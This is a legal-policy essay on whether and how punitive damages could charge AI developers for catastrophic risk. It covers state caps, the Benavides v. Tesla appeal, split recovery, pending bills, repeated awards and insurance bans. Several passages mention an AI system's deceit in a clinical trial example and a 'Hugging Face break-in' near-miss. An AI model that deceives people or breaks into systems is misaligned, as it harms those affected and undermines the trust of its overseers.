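### Bans, caps and states with neither

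Nebraska has the strictest rule. Its constitution sends penalties to public schools, and its courts have concluded that private plaintiffs cannot collect punitive damages. Even a statute could not introduce Weil's remedy there unless the money went to someone other than the plaintiff. Washington, Louisiana, Massachusetts and New Hampshire allow punitive damages only where a statute authorises them, as one in Massachusetts does for deaths caused by gross negligence. Washington's rule matters most for AI because Microsoft and Amazon are based there.

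About half the states cap punitive damages, usually at a multiple of compensation, a fixed sum, or the greater of the two. The table shows how several states' rules would affect the plaintiff in the worked example.

| State | Limit on punitive damages | Her maximum award |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | None allowed without a statute | $0 |
| Virginia | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Texas | Twice the economic loss, plus up to $750,000 for other harm such as pain | $750,000 to $4 million |
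| Florida | Three times compensation or $500,000, whichever is greater, with exceptions | $6 million |
| Indiana | Three times compensation or $50,000, whichever is greater | $6 million |
| Georgia | $250,000, but no cap in product liability suits | $250,000 or no fixed limit |
| California, New York, Delaware | No general cap | No fixed limit |

In states with no fixed cap, the single-digit ratio would still limit her to about $18 million. In California, a plaintiff must also prove the defendant's financial condition, and appeal courts usually reduce awards above about a tenth of its net worth. By that standard, a developer would have to be worth at least $32.4 billion to owe her $3.24 billion, and at least $810 billion to owe the full $81 billion. Weil's formula doesn't include the defendant's wealth, so to adopt it, California judges would have to change this rule as well as the recklessness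 requirement.

New York lets appeals judges cut an award that departs materially from what is reasonable. It also allows punitive damages in wrongful-death suits, which California mostly does not, so a family may prefer to sue under New York law.

A plaintiff whose home state restricts punitive damages may still be able to recover them. She can sue a company where it is headquartered or incorporated, which for many AI developers means California or Delaware. The court then decides which state's law governs, and for punitive damages judges often choose the law of the state where the company made the decisions at issue. In *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences* (2009), a software fault caused a heart monitor to burn a patient's heart during surgery in Washington. A Washington appeals court applied California law because the manufacturer had acted there, and upheld $8.35 million in punitive damages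 that Washington law would have barred.

Incorporation in Delaware is less useful. It lets the plaintiff sue there, but few injuries or design decisions happen in the state, so a Delaware judge would probably apply another state's law. California therefore looks like the best place for most near-miss suits under current law, even though the plaintiff would have to prove malice, oppression or fraud by someone senior at the company.

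### Benavides v. Tesla

In the Autopilot case already mentioned, a federal appeals court is now considering how Florida's cap works. In April 2019, the driver, George McGee, was looking for his dropped phone when his Model S ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 the jury put the total loss at $129 million and found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, which made Tesla's share $42.57 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, concluding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

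The two sides disagree about what the cap multiplies. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) tripled only its own $42.57 million share of the $129 million, for a maximum of $127.71 million. The plaintiffs triple the full $129 million, which gives $387 million and would leave the jury's $200 million award intact. Bloom also used the full figure, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla.

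Tesla's side relies on *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds* (2023), in which the Florida Supreme Court compared a $16 million punitive award with the $150,000 the tobacco company owed after the jury divided the fault, rather than with the full $300,000 in compensatory damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law firm also supporting Tesla, contends that this "effectively forecloses" the plaintiffs' position. Tesla, however, concedes in its own motion that the court did not expressly resolve how to read the cap. The Chamber adds that on the plaintiffs' reading, a company 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation and could owe $3 million in punitive damages. In the plaintiffs' favour, the statute refers to the compensatory damages "awarded to each claimant", and a company's small share of the fault for a crash does not necessarily make its own conduct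 less dangerous.

Florida raises the multiple to four if a company acted solely for unreasonable financial gain and its managers knew that injury was highly likely. The Washington Legal Foundation says the plaintiffs gave up that exception at a hearing. The exception would not have covered the whole award if Tesla is right about the base, since four times $42.57 million is $170.28 million.

Tesla claimed that a private pretrial agreement limited punitive damages to three times its share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total it owed from $243 million to about $172 million (Michigan Public, 2025). The plaintiffs replied that the limit was based on the total compensatory damages.

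On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to throw out the judgment or order a new trial or, failing that, to reduce the punitive damages to three times the net compensation. They argue that excessive awards deter useful innovation. Tesla also asks for a constitutional limit of one to one, which would leave $42.57 million in punitive damages. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

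The dispute matters for AI because misuse will often play a part in AI injuries. Suppose a user who misused the system was 67% responsible for the plaintiff's $2 million of harm. The developer would owe her $660,000 in compensation, and Florida's cap would be $1.98 million on Tesla's reading and $6 million on the plaintiffs'. Weil's formula would be less sensitive to the split of fault because it uses the plaintiff's fraction of the total harm. If the split were the same for all the victims, she would still have 4% of the total and receive $3.24 billion.

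The appeal could also eliminate the punitive damages. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court in *Tesla v. Banner* barred a widow from seeking them over a different fatal Autopilot crash (Capriel, 2025, *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). The court reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Bloom distinguished that case because the Benavides plaintiffs had evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers and that other manufacturers had avoided them.

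If the appeals court follows *Banner*, a developer could defend itself in Florida by showing that its safeguards matched its competitors'. That defence would protect companies best when the whole industry was taking the same risk. However, punitive claims have become somewhat easier to start. In June 2026 the Florida Supreme Court held that judges may not weigh the evidence when a plaintiff asks to add a punitive claim, and that the demanding standard of proof applies only at trial, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Perlmutter v. Federal Insurance Co*.

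### Who should receive the money

Even if state law allowed it, a $3.24 billion award would make one injured woman a billionaire because of a risk that everyone shared. Several states already divide punitive awards between the plaintiff and the public:

- **Oregon** gives the plaintiff 30%. Another 60% goes to a fund for crime victims and 10% to the courts' buildings and security.
- **Georgia** takes 75% of punitive awards in product liability suits, after deducting a share of the plaintiff's legal costs.
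- **Iowa** sends at least 75% to a civil reparations fund, unless the defendant aimed its conduct specifically at the plaintiff.
- **Indiana** sends 75% to a fund for victims of violent crime.

These split-recovery statutes do not change what the defendant owes, so they should not weaken deterrence if the case reaches judgment. But they give both sides a reason to settle. Under Indiana's cap, the plaintiff in the worked example could win at most $6 million in punitive damages and would keep $1.5 million of that. She and the developer would both gain by settling that claim privately for, say, $3 million, and the state would receive nothing.

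Laws that give the state a share of punitive damages also face legal difficulties. Colorado's highest court struck down that state's one-third share in 1991 as a taking of the plaintiff's property, but Indiana's upheld a 75% share in 2003. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Browning-Ferris v. Kelco* (1989) that the ban on excessive fines did not cover punitive damages between private parties, partly because the government had no right to a share. A state that took most of a catastrophe-scaled award would therefore make the award easier to challenge as an excessive fine.

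Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, offers a theory that would justify sharing the money. In *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages*, Sharkey (2021) argues that courts usually describe punitive damages as retribution even when they are trying to deter conduct that harms many people. She wants courts to separate the two aims. The amount needed for deterrence would equal the plaintiff's loss only by coincidence, so paying all of it to the plaintiff produces a windfall. Sharkey proposes spending the money on the wider harm through a fund, which a statute, a court or the parties to a settlement could set up. She expects the change to affect both constitutional review of the amount and whether companies can insure against punitive damages.

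Courts have occasionally created such funds without a statute. In *Dardinger v. Anthem* (2002), an insurer had mishandled coverage for a woman dying of brain cancer. The Ohio Supreme Court reduced the punitive damages to $30 million, gave her husband $10 million of that, and directed that the rest, after legal fees, go to cancer research at Ohio State University. A court in an AI case could likewise choose a cause related to the harm and an institution able to spend the money.

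The AI safety fund in Weil's 2024 draft would apply the same idea to AI. An award against one company could pay for shared safety research that each developer is tempted to leave to the others. The company would still pay the full award, provided the fund did not return the money as grants to the company's own laboratory.

If the fund took 75% of the whole $81 billion, it would struggle to manage the money, because it would receive about $61 billion from a single near-miss and perhaps nothing for years afterwards. If punitive damages were nine times the $50 million of harm, it would receive $337.5 million, which researchers could more plausibly use. The plaintiff's share should also depend on the size of the award. One per cent of $3.24 billion is $32.4 million, plenty to make her lawsuit worth bringing, but one per cent of Florida's $6 million is only $60,000.

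The fund would also create a conflict of interest, because the experts best able to testify about the probability of a catastrophe work in the small field it would support. A defence lawyer would ask each expert whether their laboratory hoped for a grant. A legislature could reduce the problem by barring witnesses and their institutions from receiving money from the case, or by spending that money on other public purposes.

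### Bills to expand or block this liability

Recent bills mostly change who pays for AI injuries or aim to protect companies from paying. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, defends Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which he helped design. A victim could recover from the developer by showing that the AI system's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any intermediary that modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. The bill would also let a court presume that the system had whatever state of mind the court would infer in a human who behaved the same way.

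This would help a near-miss plaintiff win compensation without having to identify a precaution the developer had missed. But it would not authorise punitive damages scaled to the catastrophe that was risked, and Rhode Island courts reserve punitive damages for wrongdoing close to criminal. The presumption about the system's state of mind concerns whether a tort occurred, so treating an AI system's deceit as proof of the company's malice would be a considerable stretch.

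California came closer to using punitive damages for catastrophic risk in 2024, when its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have let the attorney general seek punitive damages from developers of the largest models, though under the state's usual malice standard. A narrower California law, in effect since January 2026, bars developers and users from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. This removes one version of the defence that Ramakrishnan thought might invite punitive damages.

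Florida's Senate Bill 1616, by contrast, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. Electrek reports that the bill died in committee on 13 March 2026, though its sponsor can file it again.

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers disclose how those systems work. It would not protect reckless developers, so it would leave ordinary punitive claims mostly intact, but it would block some of the strict liability suits that Weil's plan needs. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act that September. It would create a federal right to sue over defective AI products. Neither bill would make developers pay for a catastrophe that did not happen.

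Pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law, is a greater threat to Weil's plan. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. It would have barred states from imposing civil liability and other requirements specifically on AI, but spared general laws that treated AI like other technology. An ordinary negligence suit would probably have survived, but a state statute applying Weil's formula to AI developers would not. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium that July. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but it cannot by itself displace a state's tort law.

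Weil wrote his essay against the moratorium in reply to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who feared that companies would face dozens of different state rules. Weil argues that strict liability has no compliance requirements that could vary by state, so developers have the same reason to be careful everywhere. This argument works well for compensation but is much weaker for punitive damages, since a plaintiff with a $2 million injury could get no punitive damages under Washington law and up to $6 million under Florida's. Weil accepts that there is a case for federal liability rules, which Congress could also coordinate with insurance and testing requirements.

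Federal safety regulation would not necessarily end state punitive damages. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), a jury had awarded $10 million in punitive damages over the plutonium contamination of a nuclear fuel plant worker. The U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal control of nuclear safety did not displace such awards. Four years later, Congress barred punitive damages for nuclear accidents where the government had agreed to cover the company's liability. If the government ever insured AI catastrophes, as Trout proposes, developers would probably ask for the same protection.

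### What a statute would have to specify

Treble damages are the best-known precedent for a multiplier set by legislators. Since 1890, American antitrust law has let victims of price-fixing collect three times their losses. The jury finds the actual loss, and the judge then triples it without the jurors having been told. A near-miss statute could likewise keep its formula from jurors, so that those who dislike it could not adjust their findings to reach the total they wanted.

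Antitrust law also rewards self-reporting. Since 2004, a company that reports its own cartel and cooperates with the victims has owed them only their actual losses. AI developers could receive a similar reduction in damages for promptly reporting a near-miss and handing over their records, which would partly offset the incentive to hide warnings or avoid studying the risk.

The size of the multiplier is a less helpful precedent. Trebling the damages in the worked example would add $100 million for all the plaintiffs, about 0.12% of the $81 billion. Legislators would have to authorise something much larger and make it depend on risk, which means settling these matters in the text:

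- **Who pays, and for which systems.** The statute could cover models above some level of capability or training cost. It would have to divide responsibility between the developer and whoever deployed or modified the system.
- **What replaces malice.** If the statute adopts Weil's test, it should state who has to prove the link between the plaintiff's injury and the uninsurable risk.
- **The inputs to the formula.** Legislators can fix the value of a life, the threshold for uninsurable harm, the treatment of future generations, and whether total compensable harm means expected or actual harm. They should also say whether a jury or an agency estimates the probability.
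- **Other people's fault.** The statute should say whether to count harm before or after dividing the blame, which Florida's cap left unclear enough to produce the dispute in Benavides.
- **The state's existing cap.** Without an express exemption, Florida's would reduce the $3.24 billion to $6 million.
- **Where the money goes.** The plaintiff needs enough to make the suit worthwhile, and a rule on settlements would protect the public's share.
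- **Later lawsuits.** Some states allow only one punitive award for the same product or conduct, and a new statute would need its own rule.

It would also have to define whose risk counts. A state that charged only for the danger to its own residents would answer the objection in *Gore* to one state regulating the others, and its awards would fit much more easily within constitutional limits. The plaintiff's 4% share of the $395 million risk to Californians would be $15.8 million, or 7.9 times her compensation. Courts could still object that she was collecting for risks to other people, and the developer would pay only about 0.5% of the expected harm it imposed on the world.

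In Rhode Island, with about 1.1 million residents, the same rule would produce a total of only $11 million. A federal statute covering everyone in the United States would raise the total to about $3.4 billion and the plaintiff's share to about $136 million. Because that share is 68 times her compensation, Congress would have to persuade the courts to treat it as a charge for risk rather than a punishment.

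## Dividing one penalty among many lawsuits

One model can injure people in every state, and each of them may sue. The plaintiff in the worked example suffered $2 million of the $50 million in harm, so there might be 24 other victims with losses like hers. Each could ask a different jury to punish the developer for the same release. If three juries each awarded the full $81 billion, the developer would owe $243 billion for a risk it imposed once.

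Weil's formula avoids this in theory, because each plaintiff receives only her share of the total. But a court in one state cannot make juries in another state use the same formula or the same total.

### From a cholesterol drug to asbestos

Judge Henry Friendly gave the classic account of the problem in *Roginsky v. Richardson-Merrell* (1967). The company had sold MER/29, a cholesterol-lowering drug, and withdrew it in 1962 after some users developed cataracts. Sidney Roginsky won $17,500 in compensation and $100,000 in punitive damages. Of about 75 MER/29 cases in one federal district, his was the first to reach trial, and patients had filed several hundred more elsewhere. Friendly noted that punitive damages had developed around wrongs such as assault and libel, which usually have one victim, so one award ends the matter. He could not see how courts would avoid "overkill" when a wrong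 had hundreds of victims.

Friendly knew of no principle by which the first award barred everyone else's claim to punitive damages. Such a rule would also be hard to defend to later plaintiffs who deserved just as much. The trial judge had told jurors to bear in mind how many similar suits there were, but Friendly doubted that even the most intelligent jury could make much use of that instruction without knowing what other juries would award. He saw more merit in having judges cut every award drastically, in Roginsky's case to between $5,000 and $10,000. The court cancelled the punitive award for a different reason, because there was too little evidence that senior managers had been reckless.

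Asbestos made the problem far larger. Judge Weis, dissenting in *Dunn v. HOVIC*, counted 30,401 asbestos cases pending in the federal courts alone by 1990. William Dunn had worked around asbestos insulation in the Virgin Islands, and a jury awarded him $500,000 in compensation and $25 million in punitive damages against Owens-Corning Fiberglas. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $2 million. The company asked the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the islands, to forbid repeated punitive awards in asbestos cases.

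Chief Judge Dolores Sloviter (1993), in *Dunn v. HOVIC*, refused to ban repeated punitive awards for the same conduct, because she had found no majority opinion from any court imposing such a ban and thought that Congress or the local legislature should decide. But she cut the award to $1 million, mainly because of the other awards against Owens-Corning. She also left open the argument that a company's past punishment had reached the constitutional limit, provided that the company could prove what it had actually paid. Owens-Corning could not, because it was still contesting every verdict on its list that it had not settled, and its settlements did not state how much of the money was punitive. Its annual report had predicted that asbestos claims would not seriously damage its finances, but it filed for bankruptcy in 2000.

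A federal judge in New Jersey ruled that due process limits how often courts may punish one course of conduct, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Juzwin v. Amtorg Trading Corp*, but he modified the ruling the same year. Judge Oakes (2005), in *Simon II Litigation v. Philip Morris USA*, noted that the U.S. Supreme Court had never decided whether a series of awards, each lawful by itself, could together be excessive. The Court appears not to have decided the question since.

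Judges review awards one at a time. The two Roundup awards that survived appeal in May 2025 punished the same company for selling the same product. In a case over the antipsychotic drug Risperdal, a Philadelphia judge reduced an $8 billion punitive verdict to $6.8 million, ten times the compensatory damages, according to Mayer Brown's *A $6.8 Million Band Aid* (2020). A thousand awards of that size would still cost the maker $6.8 billion.

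The ratio limit indirectly controls the total. If judges cap every award at nine times compensation, the developer in the worked example cannot owe more than $450 million in punitive damages, however many juries hear the cases. Catastrophe-scaled awards would need an exemption from that limit, which would remove the main protection most courts now apply against repeated punishment.

### One award, or credit for earlier ones

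Some legislatures have tried to stop repeated punitive awards directly. Under the Florida Statutes' *Punitive damages; limitation* (2013), a defendant can block a punitive claim by showing before trial that any American court has already awarded punitive damages for the same course of conduct. A judge can make an exception if clear and convincing evidence shows that the earlier awards were too small to punish the defendant. The judge must then deduct the earlier awards from any new one, and the jury is not told about the rule.

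The Florida Supreme Court admitted in 1994 that it was "unable to devise a fair and effective solution" itself, as it recalled in *Sheffield v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* (2021). In *Sheffield*, it applied the statute to the widow of a smoker who had died in 2007, which put her $5 million punitive award in doubt. In 2024 a Florida appeals court, in an opinion by Chief Judge Logue, upheld a ruling that the statute barred another smoker's estate from seeking punitive damages at all.

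This rule fits Weil's proposal poorly. A $10,000 punitive award in another state could block a claim for billions in Florida unless the judge applied the exception, so a developer might benefit from losing a small case early. The exception also depends on whether the company has been punished enough, not whether it has paid for the risk.

Georgia allows only one punitive award against a defendant for the same act in product liability suits (*Mack Trucks v. Conkle*), but the rule covers only awards in Georgia courts. If every state adopted the same rule, a developer could still face 50 awards.

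Both rules also require a court to decide what counts as the same conduct. Florida's definition covers the same design defect in "similar units of a product". An AI developer that updates its model every month would argue that all the versions are one product. Under Weil's formula, there should be a separate charge for each release that creates a new risk.

The table shows what happens if 25 victims each lost $2 million, all of them win, and every jury agrees that the uninsurable expected harm is $81 billion.

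| Rule | First plaintiff | Each later plaintiff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every jury charges the whole risk | $81 billion | $81 billion | $2.025 trillion |
| First jury charges the whole risk, later awards barred | $81 billion | $0 | $81 billion |
| Weil's shares, later awards barred | $3.24 billion | $0 | $3.24 billion |
| Weil's shares, minus earlier awards | $3.24 billion | $0 | $3.24 billion |
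| Weil's shares alone | $3.24 billion | $3.24 billion | $81 billion |

Combining Weil's shares with a one-award rule or a credit would therefore collect only 4% of the intended sum. A state that adopted Weil's formula would have to exempt it from both rules, because the formula already divides the total.

Crediting the developer for earlier awards could work if every jury awarded damages for the whole risk, but the highest estimate would then determine the total. Suppose three juries put the expected harm at $8.1 billion, $81 billion and $810 billion. With the credit, the developer would owe $810 billion in all, whatever the order of the trials. If each jury instead awarded damages for only a third of the harm, the total would be the average of the three estimates, about $300 billion.

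Only one rule in the table collects the right total from a single trial, and it gives all $81 billion to the first plaintiff. In *Dunn*, Sloviter considered a theory that such an award might bar later ones if the first jury understood that it was punishing the company for all its wrongdoing, but *Philip Morris v. Williams* now forbids juries to punish a company that way.

### Putting the claims before one court

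Judges often group similar suits and try a few first as test cases. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided that Meta and Google had been careless in how they built and ran their social media services. It awarded one plaintiff $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. *A Bonanza for Lawyers, a Raw Deal For Teens* (Longe, 2026), an opinion piece by a critic of such suits, reports that her lawyers had sought $1 billion in punitive damages and that the litigation has 1,600 plaintiffs. If every plaintiff won $3 million, the companies would owe $4.8 billion in punitive damages, and at $1 billion each they would owe $1.6 trillion.

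The test verdict does not bind the other plaintiffs, though it helps both sides estimate what their cases are worth. Nor does it affect claims by governments. The day before the verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties.

OpenAI may soon face something similar. Bernard and Hendrix (2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*) counted 13 new complaints against the company in two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law helped bring four of the others and had already filed a dozen in California, where the courts have combined many of them into a coordinated proceeding. A single judge can review all the punitive claims in that proceeding but has no authority over other states. Nine state courts are due to consider many of the same allegations in parallel.

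Most of these allegations concern what chatbots told their users, which is only weakly related to catastrophic risk. But the attorneys general also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa makes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. California sued over the break-in a month later. Several states are already pursuing OpenAI over the strongest near-miss so far.

For about a decade, the court overseeing the federal asbestos cases postponed punitive damages by sending claims for compensation back for trial and keeping the punitive claims, a practice the Third Circuit described in 2000. This preserved money to compensate people who were already ill. If a court did the same in cases against an AI developer, the victims would receive their compensation, but the developer might never pay punitive damages for the larger risk.

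### Why mandatory classes failed

A class action that no one can leave would settle total punitive damages in one trial. Federal rules allow this when a fund is too small to pay everyone with a claim on it. In 2002 Judge Jack Weinstein in Brooklyn approved such a class for smokers nationwide, solely to decide punitive damages. He treated the constitutional limit on total punishment as the fund. In *Simon II*, the Second Circuit overturned the order because this fund was theoretical, and nobody could tell how large it was or whether the smokers' claims would exceed it.

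A near-miss class would have a better argument than the smokers did. A developer with $20 billion facing $81 billion in claims could not pay them all, and its assets are easier to measure than a constitutional limit. The facts might also be simpler. Oakes contrasted the smokers' case with the *Exxon Valdez* litigation, in which a judge had approved a mandatory punitive class at Exxon's request. That case arose from one spill, and the same law applied in state and federal court. A single AI break-in looks more like an oil spill than decades of smoking, though victims in different states would probably still have claims under different laws.

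In Florida's Engle tobacco case, a jury awarded $145 billion in punitive damages to a class of perhaps 700,000 smokers, or about $207,000 each, when only three of them had won compensation. The Florida Supreme Court threw out the award in *Engle v. Liggett Group* (2006) because it could not judge whether the amount was reasonable without knowing the total compensation, and because the award would have bankrupted some of the companies. An $81 billion award would also face the bankruptcy objection, unless a legislature changed the rule.

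The court broke up the class but let several of the jury's findings about the companies' conduct stand for later individual suits. Courts could handle a near-miss the same way, with one trial to estimate the risk and separate trials for each victim's losses. But the first trial's result does not bind people who took no part in it. A later plaintiff could ask the judge to hold the developer to a high estimate, or ask her own jury to replace a low one, so the estimates would tend to rise unless a mandatory class or a statute prevented it.

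The Florida decision also allowed governments and private plaintiffs to seek separate punishment. The tobacco companies had already paid the state billions of dollars to settle its claims, including one for punitive damages, but the justices held that the settlement did not bar smokers from suing over their own injuries. If California won a penalty for the risk to its residents, a developer that also paid a private plaintiff's share under Weil's formula would pay for part of the same risk twice. To prevent this, a statute would have to deduct one award from the other.

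### Bankruptcy

Bankruptcy stops individual suits and brings every claim against a company before one court, including claims from other states. But when a court liquidates a company, federal law generally puts punitive claims behind those of ordinary creditors, so there is usually nothing left to pay them. According to the blog Overlawyered, Chrysler's reorganisation drew criticism for freeing the new company from punitive damages for earlier conduct.

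A company that can still pay will find bankruptcy harder to use. Johnson & Johnson tried three times to resolve its talcum powder suits by putting a subsidiary into bankruptcy, and judges rejected all three attempts, most recently in 2025. In the first, the Third Circuit found that the subsidiary was not in financial distress. A solvent developer would therefore remain exposed to repeated awards, though bankruptcy would probably protect an insolvent one.

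### Whether Weil's shares add up

Weil's shares depend on the total compensable harm, and withdrawing a system after a near-miss does not determine that total. Hundreds of suits over MER/29 were still pending five years after the drug left the market, and Owens-Corning was still fighting asbestos claims two decades after it stopped making the insulation.

Suppose the first jury estimates the total harm at $50 million and awards our plaintiff $3.24 billion for her $2 million injury. More victims come forward, and the total turns out to be $500 million. Her share should have been 0.4%, or $324 million. If later juries keep using the first estimate, the developer will owe a total of $810 billion. A court could instead divide what remains of the $81 billion among the remaining victims. The developer would then pay the right total, but the next person with a $2 million injury would receive about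 $312 million, less than a tenth of what the first plaintiff got. Friendly objected to giving this kind of advantage to whoever reaches court first.

Using expected harm in the formula avoids this problem. Each jury would divide by the harm a reasonable developer would have predicted on the day of release, so it would not need to know how many people will sue. Plaintiffs with equal losses and elasticities would receive equal awards. The developer would pay more than $81 billion if there were more victims than expected and less if there were fewer, but this does not weaken deterrence as long as the developer pays the right amount on average. This is a strong reason for legislators to choose expected harm, though the juries would still have to agree on the prediction.

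Settlements cause less trouble for Weil's shares than for a credit, because a plaintiff's share does not depend on what other victims received. The court does not have to work out how much of each confidential settlement was punitive, but it must still count the losses of people who settled. If half the victims settle and the jury leaves out their $25 million, the other half will divide the whole $81 billion instead of $40.5 billion. The developer knows which claims it has settled, and a judge could order it to disclose the figures privately.

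How much of the other $40.5 billion the developer pays would depend on how well the settling victims bargained. In principle, they should demand close to their shares. But a victim with urgent medical bills may accept far less, and the developer would keep the difference.

Some states do not allow punitive damages, which leaves another gap. If a fifth of the harm occurred in those states, nobody would collect $16.2 billion of the total. Juries elsewhere could make up the shortfall only by punishing the developer for injuries outside their own states, which would be very hard to defend after *Gore* and *Williams*.

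Only Congress could close these gaps. A 1991 study for the American Law Institute, quoted by Sloviter in *Dunn*, recommended federal legislation to authorise mandatory class actions for punitive damages in mass injury cases, because a state acting alone may give relief to outside companies at the expense of its own victims. Congress has not passed such a law. For near-misses, Congress could also require every court to use the same estimate of the risk and the same prediction of the harm for each release.

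## Collecting the award when insurance is barred

Even if a court set the right total and divided it correctly, the plaintiffs would still have to collect the money. In an ordinary injury case, the defendant's liability insurer usually pays. But several states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages. In those states, the $3.24 billion owed to the plaintiff in the worked example would have to come from the developer's own assets.

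### Why states disagree

The Texas Supreme Court illustrated the disagreement in *Fairfield Insurance Company v. Stephens Martin Paving, LP* (2008) with two drunk-driving cases. In *McNulty* (1962), a driver in Florida owed his victim $37,500 in compensation and $20,000 in punitive damages. A federal appeals court made his insurer pay only the compensation. It reasoned that insurance for compensation helps protect innocent victims from loss, but that insurance against punishment would give wrongdoers "a freedom of misconduct". In *Lazenby* (1964), Tennessee's highest court made the insurer pay both. The judges doubted that losing insurance cover would deter drivers who ignored the criminal law, and thought that policyholders would expect to be covered.

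California sided with *McNulty*, and its leading case is the California Supreme Court's *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Transamerica Ins. Co.* (1999). Solaglas had installed a truck's windscreen with silicone, although the truck maker's manual required urethane. In a crash the windscreen popped out, and the driver went through the gap and became quadriplegic. Solaglas's insurer, Transamerica, refused to settle within the policy limits, and a jury then awarded $5.1 million in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages.

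Insurers covered the compensation. PPG, which had taken over Solaglas, sued Transamerica for the $1 million in punitive damages, arguing that it would have avoided them if Transamerica had settled. The court rejected the claim by four votes to three. It held that an insurer's carelessness should not reduce the penalty for deliberate wrongdoing. It added that punishment would lose its purpose if the insurer paid and passed the cost on to the public, and that California forbids insuring punitive damages.

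The Delaware Supreme Court, by contrast, allowed insurance to cover punitive damages in *Whalen v. On-Deck, Inc.* (1986). A weighted practice ring made for baseball bats came off a narrower softball bat and hit Clyde Whalen in the face. He accused the manufacturer of knowing about the risk and giving no warning, and won $154,345 in compensation and $60,000 in punitive damages. The court found no evidence that Delaware had a policy against insuring such awards, and would not void part of a contract without that evidence. The judges also thought that higher premiums, or the loss of insurance, would still punish the company.

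The Texas judges counted 25 states that generally allowed insurance for punitive damages and eight that broadly prohibited it. But counting states understates the prohibition's importance. *A Deeper Dive into United States Punitive Damages*, a paper by Chubb, one of the world's largest insurers, reports that most American economic activity takes place in states that restrict this insurance or have not settled the question. By some data, nearly all punitive awards are also made in those states.

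Weil's proposal fits Delaware's reasoning much better than California's, because he wants the award to work as a price, and an insurance premium is a price paid in advance. California's rule also depends on section 533 of its Insurance Code, under which insurers do not pay for losses caused by the insured's wilful acts. Weiss's *Insurability of Punitive Damage Awards* explains that courts apply that section to punitive damages because the plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud.

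If a legislature dropped that requirement for near-misses, as Weil proposes, section 533 would not apply to a developer that had done nothing wilful. A court might still bar coverage because the award is called "punitive damages", so the statute should explicitly allow insurers to cover it. A Virginia statute already does this for punitive damages arising from negligence, including wilful negligence, but not from intentional acts.

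### Answering for an employee

Some states that forbid this insurance make an exception for vicarious liability, liability for another person's wrong, usually an employee's. Weiss lists Minnesota, Connecticut and Florida. Texas courts have reasoned similarly that making a whole company pay for one employee's act may "penalize the many for the wrongful act of one", though they do not allow coverage in extreme cases.

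The exception would rarely help an AI developer in California, where the plaintiff must already prove malice by someone senior. It might help in Florida if courts treated AI systems like employees, an idea from earlier research cited in Trout (2024), *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. The developer in the clinical trial example would then be liable for the system's deceit rather than its own, and its insurer might have to pay.

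### Favourable-law clauses and offshore policies

Companies also use most-favourable-jurisdiction clauses to get around the prohibition. These let a company and its insurer choose the law of a state that allows the insurance, provided they have some connection with it. The state can be where the wrong happened, where the company is incorporated or where the insurer issued the policy, according to *Punitive Damages, Extra Contractual Obligations, and Losses In Excess of Policy Limits* (2023), a paper by TransRe, which insures other insurers. So a developer incorporated in Delaware could choose Delaware law.

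Delaware's courts would probably accept that choice. Noreuil and Gill (2021), in *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Fraud Is Insurable Under D&O Policy*, report a ruling that even losses from a chief executive's fraud were insurable. But a California court could refuse to enforce the clause. PropertyCasualty360 (2008), in *Insuring Uninsurable Punitive Damages*, judged such clauses more likely to succeed under British than American law.

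Companies can also buy a "punitive wrap", a separate policy issued outside the United States, often in Bermuda, to cover punitive awards that the domestic policy cannot pay. These policies specify Bermuda law and are designed to keep coverage disputes out of American courts. According to TransRe, the punitive award must come from the same incident as an award of compensation, and the insurer pays only after a final judgment, when no appeals are left. Compensation paid under the domestic policy also reduces the amount available under the wrap. TransRe concludes that these policies are "almost never triggered".

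The wrap pays only after the company has paid the punitive damages itself, so a developer that could not pay a catastrophe-scaled award would receive nothing. The coverage is also limited. Chubb offers up to $50 million, which could cover the $18 million award that the usual constitutional limits might allow the plaintiff, but only 1.5% of a $3.24 billion award.

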